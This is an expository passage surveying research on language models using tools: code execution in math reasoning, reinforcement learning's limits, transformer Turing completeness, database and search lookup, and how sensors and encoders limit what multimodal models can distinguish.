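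Their examples suggest how code can help with a problem that also needs insight. One problem concerns a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, whose corners all lie on a circle of radius a + b. It asks for how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, such a polygon exists for some unequal a and b. The model wrote x for the share of a in a + b and reduced the geometry to one equation:

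m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then wrote a program that checked all 10,000 pairs for a solution and counted 940. Finding the equation took insight rather than code, but the equation would have been of little use without the program, because 10,000 numerical checks would not fit into the answer's limit of 16,384 tokens. Code may be unusual among computation tools in helping this much, since studies of image tools often find little gain, as a later section describes.

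More frequent use of Python didn't bring further gains. Lin and Xu wanted the model to run code earlier in its reasoning, and first tried adding a bonus for early code to the reward, but this made training unstable. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, the reward for correctness cancels out of the advantage and only differences in the bonus remain. About half of the correct attempts then get a negative advantage because they ran code later than the others. Lin and Xu solved this by adding a small bonus directly to the advantage, capped so that it can never make a correct attempt's advantage negative. The first code call then came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

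### The "invisible leash" on reinforcement learning

The model with Python in the table went through reinforcement learning and the text-only model did not, so the gains combine the effect of the tool with the effect of the training. Lin and Xu did train a text-only version in the same way and plotted its accuracy during training, but they left it out of the comparison at 256 attempts.

The "invisible leash" claim would limit how much the training could explain by itself. It holds that reinforcement learning with checked answers makes a model more likely to produce solutions that it already produced occasionally, and rarely gives it new ones. This is plausible given the training method, because if all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. An early version of the paper by Wu and colleagues contained a theorem, quoted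 by Lin and Xu, that the trained model's support (the set of texts to which it gives a nonzero probability) lies within the original model's support. But softmax gives every text a nonzero probability in both models, so the theorem rules out nothing in practice. The current version relies on measurements instead.

Wu and colleagues tested models before and after reinforcement learning on the same questions, with hundreds or thousands of attempts at each. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both versions solved everything. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the original scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the original 40%. Across all tests, one trained model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed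 175 that the original had solved. All eight models in the study lost more questions than they gained after training.

A model given thousands of attempts can also get answers right by luck, since most of these tests check only the final answer. On AIME 2024, the original model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, and a trained version solved 83.3%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost always find the right one in that many attempts. The original model's lead may therefore partly reflect more varied guesses.

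These results suggest that training accounts for part of the gain at one attempt in Lin and Xu's experiment, and for much less of the gain at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu used a reinforcement-learning method called DAPO. When Wu and colleagues applied DAPO to a different Qwen model without tools, it lowered the model's score at 256 attempts on four of six mathematics tests.

*Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because it used the same reinforcement learning with and without a calculator. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 46 from 3, 7 and 25 by calculating 3 × 7 + 25. On 1,024 new problems, the calculator raised the success rate from 50.6% to 56.6% with one attempt and from 66.6% to 74.0% with 16 attempts.

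Before reinforcement learning, their calculator model had scored 35.8% with one attempt and 73.7% with 16. The training added 21 points with one attempt and almost nothing with 16, and models trained with three other methods scored between 70.8% and 76.7% with 16 attempts. This fits the leash claim, because the calculator brought more problems within reach and the training mainly made the model solve them more reliably. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the calculator models had first learned from worked solutions in which Xu and Wang had corrected the arithmetic mistakes.

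Reinforcement learning might still let agents that take several steps with a tool solve new problems. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. The researchers gave an agent 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed two searches in a row, before and after training. The trained agent solved five questions that the original never solved, and failed one that the original had solved. With only six questions differing, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The paper also concludes that training shifted the agent towards strategies it already had, which is close to the leash claim.

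### Why one fixed transformer cannot add every sum

The arguments so far concern windows of a given size. Theorists also study what a system could compute with inputs of any length, and they compare it with a *Turing machine*, an imaginary computer with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table specifies what symbol to write, which state comes next and whether the head moves one cell. With enough time, a Turing machine can run any known computer program. A system is *Turing complete* if it can compute everything that Turing machines can.

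*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is not Turing complete if it works with finite precision. Finite precision here means that every number in the network has at most q decimal places and anything above 10^q overflows. The result holds even if the transformer can reason in text before it answers. Many earlier proofs reached the opposite conclusion because they built a different network for each input length, while this proof requires one network to handle all lengths.

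The proof uses a repeating string, such as 1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1. Each additional "+ 1" changes the correct answer, but Qiao and colleagues show that once the sum is long enough, adding a certain number C more of them no longer changes the network's output.

The network represents the distance between two tokens with sines and cosines. After rounding, these values repeat exactly, so the network can't tell some distances apart. C is chosen so that adding C extra copies shifts the earlier tokens to a distance the network can't distinguish from the original one.

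At each layer, the network then takes a weighted average over the earlier tokens. Each token gets a positive number that depends on its relevance, and its weight is that number divided by the sum of the numbers for all tokens. Suppose the string contains more than 10^(2q) matching copies. If the number for each copy rounds to zero, further copies add nothing. Otherwise each number is at least 10^(−q), so the sum exceeds 10^(2q) × 10^(−q) = 10^q and overflows. Dividing by the overflowed sum gives every token a weight of zero, so further copies again make no difference.

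The same reasoning applies from one layer to the next, and then from one output token to the next. The network therefore writes the same answer for n ones as for n + C ones, and at least one answer is wrong.

Even with only three decimal places, the proof needs a length of more than a million copies for every layer of the network. Real chips also use floating-point numbers, which round and overflow differently from the numbers in the proof. The theorem therefore sets a limit in principle, but doesn't explain why current models make mistakes in sums that fit easily into their context windows.

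Qiao and colleagues also study transformers with unlimited precision. In these, changing one earlier token in an input of length n changes the scores for the next token by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1) / n, where L is the number of layers, and this bound shrinks towards zero as the input grows. But two long expressions that differ only in one symbol, one ending in "+ 1" and the other in "× 1", can have the answers 1 and 0, so the network can't keep a fixed margin between right and wrong answers for such pairs. It is still an open question whether a transformer with unlimited precision is Turing complete when no such margin is required.

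### An agent that can simulate any Turing machine

An agent can avoid the problem by keeping the long string outside the network. Qiao and colleagues define an agent with a text memory, two finite-precision transformers and four simple tools. In each cycle, the first transformer reads the memory and signals whether to stop. If the work isn't finished, one tool copies a short segment from the memory, the second transformer rewrites it, and another tool puts it back. The other two tools detect the stop signal and remove the markers from the final output.

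Suppose the agent simulates a Turing machine that adds one to a binary number. The number is 1011, or eleven, and the head is on the last digit. The memory contains `101[carry]1`, where the bracket shows the machine's state and comes just before the digit under the head. The machine turns a 1 into a 0 and moves left, or turns a 0 into a 1 and halts.

The copying tool returns `1[carry]1`, and the second transformer rewrites it as `[carry]10`, so the memory becomes `10[carry]10`. The next cycle gives `1[carry]000`. In the third cycle, the head is on a 0, and the memory becomes `1[halt]100`. The first transformer detects the halt marker, and the agent outputs 1100, which is twelve in binary.

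The second transformer receives only the state and the two digits around it, however long the number is. The first transformer reads the entire memory but only has to detect one marker. The tools find, copy and replace text without doing any arithmetic, and the same tools work for every Turing machine. Dale Schuurmans had already shown in 2023 that language models with external memory are computationally universal, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge. Their construction is closer to how current agents work and adds at most moderate overhead per machine step.

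It is no surprise that agents that can run Python are universal, because Python is Turing complete if it has unlimited memory. The theorem is more interesting because it shows how little the tools need to do. But it only shows that suitable networks exist. Qiao and colleagues set the networks' weights by hand, and the proof doesn't imply that training would find them. The proof also assumes that every tool call gives exactly the right result. In addition, a Turing machine needs many steps for work that an ordinary processor does in one.

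In their experiments, three language models evaluated 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one condition, the model had to answer in a single response, with room for written reasoning. In the other, the model worked as an agent. It picked the next operator, a tool fetched the two numbers next to it, the model computed the result, and another tool wrote it back into the expression. At 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air.

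Over all 1,300 expressions, GLM4.5-air's mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126 when it worked as an agent, but its failures to follow the required format or finish within the output limit rose from 11 to 90. These results show that external memory can reduce mistakes in a long calculation, although the agent also used many more model calls, about 60 for an expression with 30 operators. The expressions are far too short to test the theorem about unbounded inputs.

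On short expressions, the agent sometimes did worse than the single response, because one bad call is enough to spoil the answer.

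## Looking up facts in databases and search engines

External memory can store facts as well as long calculations. Suppose a language model has to answer questions about the birthplace, birth date, address and occupation of a million people. Training can either store these facts in the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in its network (*in-weight learning*), or teach the model to look them up in a database (*in-tool learning*). *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that in-weight learning takes more parameters as the number of facts grows, while a model of fixed size can look up any number of them.

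### How many facts fit into a model

The proof for in-weight learning works by counting possible databases. In the paper's data, a birthplace has 7 possible values, a birth date 16,800, an address 213 and an occupation 100. That gives 7 × 16,800 × 213 × 100, or about 2.5 billion, possible entries for one person, and (2.5 billion)^N possible databases of N people.

A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings. Each setting produces one fixed set of answers, so it can match at most one database. A model that could learn any of the possible databases needs at least one setting for each:

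2^(bP) ≥ (2.5 billion)^N

The base-2 logarithm of 2.5 billion is about 31.2, which is the number of bits in one person's entry. Taking logarithms on both sides gives

P ≥ 31.2 · N / b

Storing facts about a million people takes at least 2 million 16-bit parameters. Trained models store much less per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the same facts would take about 15.6 million parameters.

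Other studies got different rates. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, measured 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter on random sequences. Depending on the rate, a model needs between 9 million and 62 million parameters for a million people. At any of these rates, the number of parameters needed grows in proportion to the number of people.

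The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. When Houliston and colleagues made relatives more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to memorise the data.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. But a model reaches this rate only after training on each fact many times. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), storing 2 bits per parameter took 1,000 exposures per fact, and 100 exposures gave only 1 bit.

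Rare facts are therefore the hardest to learn. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled more than 8,900 scholarly references. Among 16 of these models, model size and the topic's frequency in the training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models on factual questions that ranged from common knowledge to very obscure details. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did not score measurably higher than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. This makes sense, because better training can teach a small model to calculate more efficiently, but no calculation gives the founding year of an obscure museum, so the model has to store the year or look it up.

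### A network that copies names and answers

A model with a database still has to turn each question into a query and each result into an answer. Houliston and colleagues prove that an eight-layer transformer can do both by copying.

Given the question "When was Kenny McRoy born?", the network recognises "When was" as the start of a question about a birth date and writes the fixed beginning of the query, `FIND birth_date FOR`. It then computes the length of the name. If, for simplicity, each word and the question mark count as one token, the question mark comes four tokens after "was". Two of those four tokens are "born" and "?", so the name has two tokens.

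The name, the words after it and the beginning of the query add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 tokens. The network copies the token seven places back, which is "Kenny". It does the same for the next token, which gives "McRoy". When the database returns 19/05/1998, the network copies the date into its answer in a similar way.

The number of parameters the model needs doesn't depend on the number of people, because the copying works for any name, but it grows with the number of attributes, at most as the square. The proof assumes fixed question wordings, a maximum name length and a database with correct entries. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

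### When models switch from memorising to looking up

Houliston and colleagues trained small transformers with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters from scratch. For each number of facts, they recorded the smallest model that answered at least 95% of the questions correctly.

Models that had to memorise facts needed about 8.1 more parameters for each additional fact. A fact contains 7.8 bits on average, so the models stored slightly less than 1 bit per parameter. At this rate, storing the facts about a million people would take about 33 million parameters.

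Models with a database also needed more parameters as the number of facts grew, but only up to around 1,000 facts, or 250 people. When tested on databases of facts they had not seen in training, models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. They had memorised their training data instead of using the database. Above that number, accuracy on new databases rose sharply, because the models had learned a general procedure for looking things up. The exact threshold probably depends on the models and the data, but the result suggests that a model needs varied examples to learn to use a tool properly.

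With ordinary text, the benefit of lookup levels off as the collection grows. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports that, in the median case, a collection with one token of text per model parameter provided 91% of the largest gain, and collections up to 20 times that size added little. Although the theorem guarantees that a model can look up any number of facts, only facts that help answer a benchmark's questions can raise its score. The paper also found that retrieval helped smaller models and models with less training more, on seven of nine benchmarks.

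### Teaching new facts to a pretrained model

Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned six pretrained models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on 500 to 50,000 invented facts. One version of each model memorised the facts and the other learned to query the database. The researchers then tested general language ability with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a text.

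Memorising lowered the HellaSwag scores, especially for small models and large sets of facts. Even the larger models' scores fell beyond about 10,000 facts. Models that learned to use the database kept almost all their ability. They learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps, however many facts the database contained, while memorising took longer as the number of facts grew.

Of the paper's two explanations for the decline, the more likely is that training on the new facts disturbs what the model has already learned. If so, mixing ordinary text into the training data might reduce the damage. The other explanation, limited capacity, is unlikely because the 50,000 facts contain only about 390,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest model could store 270 million bits, so the new facts would take up less than 0.2% of its capacity.

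Memorised facts do have one advantage. The model can answer immediately, without writing a query and waiting for the result.

### Searches that depend on earlier results

The question about Kenny McRoy contains everything needed for the query. Suppose instead that the tomato grower asks which town is home to the company that bred a certain tomato variety. The assistant has to search for the company first, then for its address. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* that the first passage supplies the name needed for the second query. If an assistant can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help unless it guesses the company or finds both facts on the same page.

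Zhai and colleagues therefore count searches as well as attempts. *PASS@(k,T)* is pass@k with each attempt limited to T rounds of search. If c out of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is

PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For a question with one success in 64 attempts, this gives 1.6% for k = 1, 50% for k = 32 and 100% for k = 64. At k = 64, a single success is enough for a question to count as solvable.

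The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 100 questions that each link two facts. Every question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and each search returned the paragraph whose words best matched the query. They compared the original model with one trained with reinforcement learning on 200 training questions and one trained to imitate worked solutions to the same questions. The table shows the percentage of test questions solved.

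| Model | 1 attempt, up to 5 searches | 64 attempts, 1 search | 64 attempts, up to 5 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3 | 67 | 77 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5 | 71 | 81 |
| Imitation | 27.4 | 54 | 73 |

Without any searches, the original model solved only 3 questions in 64 attempts, so most of its success depended on information from the paragraphs. But it solved 67 with a single search, so most of the questions could be solved without a second one. The words of a question may have matched the second paragraph directly, or the model may have known or guessed the linking name.

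The differences are too small to establish Zhai and colleagues' conclusions that reinforcement learning expands the set of questions the model can solve and that imitation shrinks it. The five gains and one loss after reinforcement learning could easily be due to chance, as discussed in the previous section. After imitation, the model gained three questions and lost seven, a split that would occur by chance about one time in three.

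The scores also vary from one test to the next. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 80 questions with up to two searches, 78 with up to three and 81 with up to five. Allowing more searches shouldn't make a question harder, so differences of two or three points may be noise. A version saved shortly before the end of training scored 78, only one point above the original model.

The direct comparison between the two kinds of training is more convincing. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation, a split that would occur by chance about one time in 50. But the comparison includes only one model of each kind. The difference may also come from variety, because a model that keeps repeating the same searches has fewer chances to find the answer. In 64 attempts at a question, the model trained by imitation tried about 15 different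 sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the one trained with reinforcement learning.

The five questions that the model answered correctly only after training suggest what reinforcement learning may have improved. On these questions, the original model found the right first paragraph but then used it badly, for example by searching for a reworded version of the question. The trained model copied the linking name into its next search, much as the network in Houliston and colleagues' proof copies a name into a query.

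In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same metric on four other tasks and found larger gains. In one, agents queried databases in SQL. With eight attempts of up to ten turns each, reinforcement learning raised a four-billion-parameter model's success rate from 33.5% to 46.0%. With a quarter of the turns, the model scored 23.1% both before and after this training. Eight attempts are too few to tell whether the original model could never have solved the additional tasks.

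Training seems to have mainly helped these agents recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns. On two of the other tasks, the trained model chose the better action in about two thirds of situations that followed an error, but in fewer than half of situations overall.

For someone who asks a question once, a model's success rate on the first attempt matters more than what it could do in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can improve first-attempt success a great deal. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model with only 0.8 billion parameters to use a search tool, and their best run raised its average score on seven sets of questions from 9.2% to 35.2%.

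### What lookup cannot repair

Lookup fails if the database doesn't contain the fact, and a search engine can also miss a document that is in its index. Many search engines convert each document and each query into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and return the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) uses another counting argument to show that embeddings of a given length can't produce every possible selection of documents. For example, an engine that can return any set of 1,000 documents out of a million, with a moderate gap in similarity between these and the rest, needs embeddings of almost 3,300 numbers each. Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000.

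In practice, search can fail long before it reaches this limit. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and asked questions such as who likes apples, each with two correct results. Leading embedding models in 2025 struggled to get 20% of the correct descriptions into their top 100 results. The counting bound doesn't explain this failure, because returning any pair out of a million documents requires only 12 numbers per embedding. BM25, a keyword search method, was almost perfect on the same task, but its score fell by almost 90% on a smaller version that replaced the original words with synonyms.

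Database entries can also be false or outdated. If the database lists an address that Kenny McRoy left years ago, the network in the proof copies the old address into its answer, because it treats true and false entries alike. A model can notice the error only if it has conflicting information, such as a newer record or a memorised fact. A second source doesn't help if it copied the address from the first. Databases are easier to correct than models because changing one entry changes every later answer that uses it, but a new error in that entry affects those answers too.

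Finally, a model may not know what it needs to ask. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents, which search many sources and write long reports. They removed details from existing test questions, imitating the kinds of omission they had found in researchers' first questions. In one example, they replaced "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers", so the agent could no longer tell that the question excluded aspirin.

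When details were missing from the request, the three agents in the study wrote reports that met the original request less well. For the two agents whose citations the researchers checked, the cited sources still supported the claims about as often as before. The agents searched more widely and filled the gaps with assumptions from their training. More searching couldn't recover what the user had left out, but asking the user could have. The agents rarely noticed that a detail was missing, and when they did, they often continued without asking.

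## How sensors limit the distinctions a system can draw

An assistant can ask a user about a detail missing from a question, but if the detail concerns the physical world, the answer has to come through a sensor, which may not pick it up. For *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) filmed people handling everyday objects, including two amber bottles that look almost the same although only one is full. If the liquid makes no difference to the video, reasoning about the video cannot establish which bottle is full, but lifting both bottles would.

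### States that no evidence can separate

Two states are *indistinguishable* for a system if every observation is equally likely in both, whatever the system does. In symbols, the states s and s′ are indistinguishable if

P(o | s, a) = P(o | s′, a)

for every sequence of actions a that the system can take and every sequence of observations o that could follow. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes probabilities, shows what follows from this:

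P(s | o, a) / P(s′ | o, a) = [P(s) / P(s′)] × [P(o | s, a) / P(o | s′, a)]

The last fraction is always 1, so the observations don't change the odds. If the system thought at the start that the left bottle was twice as likely to be the full one, it should still think so after an hour of video. Its guesses may often be right, but only because of what it believed beforehand.

The words "whatever the system does" matter, because the same sensor gives different information after different actions. According to *TouchThinker* (2026), pressing an object mainly reveals its hardness, sliding a finger over it reveals friction, and rotating it reveals texture. Two cushions that are indistinguishable to a hand resting beside them may be easy to tell apart for a hand that can squeeze. (A later section deals with actions that separate possible causes.)

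### Processing a reading adds no information about the state

Sensors often give partial information, which calls for a measure. The *mutual information* I(S; O) is the number of bits by which an observation O reduces uncertainty about the state S, on average. If Z is anything that a program computes from the observation alone, the *data-processing inequality* holds:

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; O)

A thermometer that distinguishes 64 equally likely temperatures gives six bits of information. If it groups the temperatures in pairs, it gives five. Averaging, filtering or a very large neural network can't recover the sixth bit, and the best possible guess between the two temperatures in a pair is right half the time. Converting the reading to Fahrenheit loses nothing because the conversion is reversible, while replacing the reading with "hot" or "cold" leaves at most one bit.

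The inequality doesn't apply when the program has another source of information, such as a second thermometer, because its output then no longer depends on the first reading alone. This is the formal basis for separating computation-bound from information-bound gains.

### A lamp and a heater

Suppose a room contains a lamp and a heater, each independently on or off with equal probability. The room has four equally likely states, so describing its full state takes two bits. The table gives a light sensor's readings for two ways of wiring the room.

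| Lamp | Heater | Light reading, separate circuits | Light reading, shared circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| Off | On | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 100 | 100 |
| On | On | 100 | 90 |

With separate circuits, the light sensor shows only whether the lamp is on, which is one bit. A thermometer can supply the other bit, as long as the lamp gives off little heat.

If the heater and lamp share a circuit, the heater draws enough current to dim the lamp. A light reading of 90 then means that both are on, and 100 means that only the lamp is. The light sensor alone can therefore show whether the heater is on, even though it doesn't respond to heat. This works only while the lamp is on, because a dark room looks the same with the heater on or off. The reading gives two bits when the lamp is on and one bit when it is off, and each happens half the time, so the average is 1.5 bits. A system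 that can also switch on the lamp can get the missing information by noting that the lamp was off, turning it on, and checking whether it is dim.

This works only if the sensor has enough resolution and the system connects a reading of 90 with the heater. A sensor that outputs only "light" or "dark" gives one bit with either wiring. A model trained to predict a long record of light readings could learn part of the connection by itself. It would find that the lamp has two levels of brightness, and it could predict the changes better by representing something that switches on and off and dims the lamp. A quantity like this, which a system has to infer from observations because no sensor measures it directly, is a *latent variable*. To learn that the dimming comes from a heater rather than a kettle, the model would also need thermometer readings, a description in words, or a chance to flip the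 switches.

Physicists used the same kind of inference to establish that electrons exist. In 1897 J. J. Thomson sent cathode rays through a glass tube and measured how far electric and magnetic fields moved the glowing spot at the far end. The distances fitted a stream of particles with far more charge relative to their mass than any known atom, though none of his instruments showed an electron directly. He could infer this because the particles' mass and charge affected where the spot appeared. A learned model can also represent things that no sensor measures directly, as long as they affect the readings.

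### General knowledge and the facts of the present case

Sensor readings are not a trained model's only source of information, because its training data also carries some. If D stands for the training data, the inequality becomes

I(S; Z | D) ≤ I(S; O | D)

where both sides take the same training as given. Training can greatly increase how much a reading reveals. A light reading of 90 says nothing about the heater to a system that knows nothing about the wiring, and settles the matter for one that does. But the wiring is general knowledge, and the training data can't contain whether the heater is on this afternoon. The exception is a case that the training data already covers, such as the height of a famous mountain.

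General knowledge can also pull a model away from what its sensors show. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) asked six vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to name the colour of recoloured objects in photographs, such as a purple banana. On clear images, the models gave the colour in the picture 64 to 79% of the time. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. As the researchers drained the colour from the photographs, this effect grew in relative terms in five of the six models. Relying more on what bananas usually look like makes some sense when the picture is unclear, but the usual colour is not evidence about this particular banana.

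### How a signal becomes input to a model

Between the world and the model's answer, a signal passes through several steps, and each can erase distinctions.

Most digital sensors measure at regular intervals. To capture a vibration properly, a sensor has to take more than two samples per cycle, so a sensor taking 98 samples per second can capture only vibrations below 49 cycles per second, a ceiling called the *Nyquist limit*. A faster vibration can look like a slower one or disappear from the readings. At exactly 98 cycles per second, every sample falls at the same point in the vibration's cycle, so the readings stay constant, as if nothing were moving.

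Spatial resolution has a similar effect. If software shrinks a photograph by averaging each block of 16 pixels into one, different blocks with the same average become identical. Enlarging the small copy doesn't restore the lost detail, though it might still be visible by zooming in on the original.

The raw signal then goes to the *encoder*, the part of a model that turns it into the numbers the model works with. A common type of image encoder cuts the picture into square patches, converts the pixels of each patch into a list of numbers, and runs the lists through a transformer that relates the patches to one another. The language model can then process the resulting lists alongside its text tokens.

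Engineers often train encoders jointly with text. In *contrastive training*, the model receives a batch of signals with their captions and learns which caption belongs to which signal. For signal i, it computes the probability of the right match as

p = exp(sim(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(xᵢ, tⱼ)/τ)

Here xᵢ is the encoded signal, the tⱼ are the encoded captions, sim measures how similar two encodings are, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect p. If there are three captions and sim/τ is 2 for the right one and 0 for the others, p is 79%. Training adjusts both encoders to raise p, so it favours distinctions that help match signals to captions. If no caption mentions the number of mugs on a table, an encoder that loses the number can match captions just as well.

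An encoder can make two inputs indistinguishable even after the sensor has separated them. Xie and Alanwar review several examples. CLIP, a widely used image encoder trained on captions, gives nearly the same numbers to some pairs of images that any person can tell apart, and models built on it answer basic questions about these pairs incorrectly. In speech, encoders trained for transcription suppress pitch, volume and the speaker's identity in their later layers. One test used 2,000 synthetic clips in which the words contradict the voice, such as a young voice claiming to be elderly. When asked about the voice, twelve models gave the answer that matched the sound in only 6 to 31% of cases, and on average they gave the answer that matched the words in 64%.

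However, part of the information about the voice did reach the language model, which failed to use it. A system can ignore a signal it receives because training never required using it. Xie and Alanwar trained a robot policy on camera images with a coloured square in one corner, where each of ten colours stood for one task. The written instruction also identified the task and was enough to do well in training, so the policy never learned to use the squares. When square and instruction later disagreed, the policy carried out the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task that matched the square in only 7 to 8% of trials.

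### Wearable sensors

*SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) applied joint training to data from Fitbit and Pixel watches. The watches measure pulse, acceleration, air pressure, skin temperature and the electrical conductance of the skin. The paper converts these signals into 26 features per minute, such as heart rate and number of steps, so each day becomes a table of 26 × 1,440 numbers. Written out as text, one day would take over 200,000 tokens. The encoder instead treats the table like an image and cuts it into patches. The training data covered 59.7 million hours from 103,643 people in 127 countries.

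Heart-rate data doesn't come with captions, as photographs often do, so the researchers generated captions automatically. *Statistical* captions give figures such as the day's average heart rate. *Structural* captions describe trends and spikes, and *semantic* captions name events, such as a bike ride from minute 550 to 561.

The researchers tested the model by having it choose among the names of 20 activities. They scored it by AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random example of an activity above a random example of something else. Guessing gives 0.5. SensorLM reached 0.84, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B, two general models from Google, got 0.51 and 0.50 when given a shortened table of the readings. Newer general models may do better. A user would find SensorLM less accurate than its AUROC suggests, since its average accuracy across the 20 activities was 31%, compared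 with 5% for guessing.

The choice of captions had a large effect. The middle column below gives the AUROC when the model matches activity names directly to the data. For the right-hand column, the researchers used labelled examples to train a simple classifier on the encoder's output.

| Captions used in training | Matching names directly | Classifier with labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 0.51 | 0.76 |
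| Structural | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Semantic | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Structural and semantic | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Without semantic captions, the model could only guess at the activities' names because it had no link between the sensor patterns and the words. Its encoder still kept a good deal of information about the activities, as the classifier's scores show. Adding statistical captions to the other two types made the results worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to daily averages having little to do with individual activities.

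The model could also recognise some activities that its training captions never named. It did better when these resembled familiar ones, as snowboarding resembles skiing. In these cases, what the text encoder has learned about related words helps the model classify a pattern that nobody has labelled.

### Touch

Video and touch often carry different information about the same object. For *TouchBench*, five people wore a head camera and a glove with 132 pressure sensors and 5 finger-bend sensors, read about 98 times per second. The 900 clips show tasks such as lifting bottles, squeezing balls and pressing pillows. Most questions require a comparison, such as which of two bottles contains more liquid. The property is visible in some clips, as with a transparent bottle, and hidden in others, as with an opaque one.

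Given only video, four models averaged 66.4% accuracy when comparing visible properties and 49.8% when comparing hidden ones, where guessing gives 50%. The gap remained when Zeng and colleagues looked only at tasks that have both a visible and a hidden version, so it isn't just due to harder tasks. Answers to questions about hidden properties also depended heavily on irrelevant details. When the researchers swapped the order of the two clips, the models picked the same clip again less than half the time.

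The researchers then summarised each glove recording in 34 numbers, such as peak force and contact area, and added them to the prompt as text. They also fine-tuned one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on data from four participants at a time and tested it on the fifth. The table shows percentage accuracy on hidden properties.

| Input | Four models, no further training | Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 49.8 | 67.4 |
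| Touch as text | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| Video and touch as text | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Video and a learned touch encoder | – | 67.3 |

Touch added information. When the researchers replaced the touch data with those of another clip, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 59.8%. After fine-tuning, the gain over video was largest for questions about ball inflation, at almost 30 points, while accuracy on questions about phone vibration stayed at chance. Phones usually vibrate well above the glove's limit of 49 cycles per second, so the glove may not have captured the difference.

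The fine-tuned model's score of 67.4% on hidden properties with video alone is harder to explain. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to use indirect visual clues, such as the thickness of a bundle of stretched rubber bands. These clues would work like the dimmed lamp. A chance-level score therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing from a signal, since training may reveal a trace that nobody had noticed.

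The 34 figures were computed from the same glove recordings that the learned encoder received, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information than the recordings. The figures still helped the model more, because it could already interpret words and numbers, while the encoder had to learn its own representation from little data. A larger encoder or more data might reverse the result. Paired touch data is slow to collect. For *RCT* (2026), a robot pressed touch sensors against 122 materials to record 29,279 frames, and two people felt every material by hand to choose words for it. *Touch-R1* (2026) assembled over a million synchronised pairs of touch recordings from four types of sensor, which is still small next to image collections.

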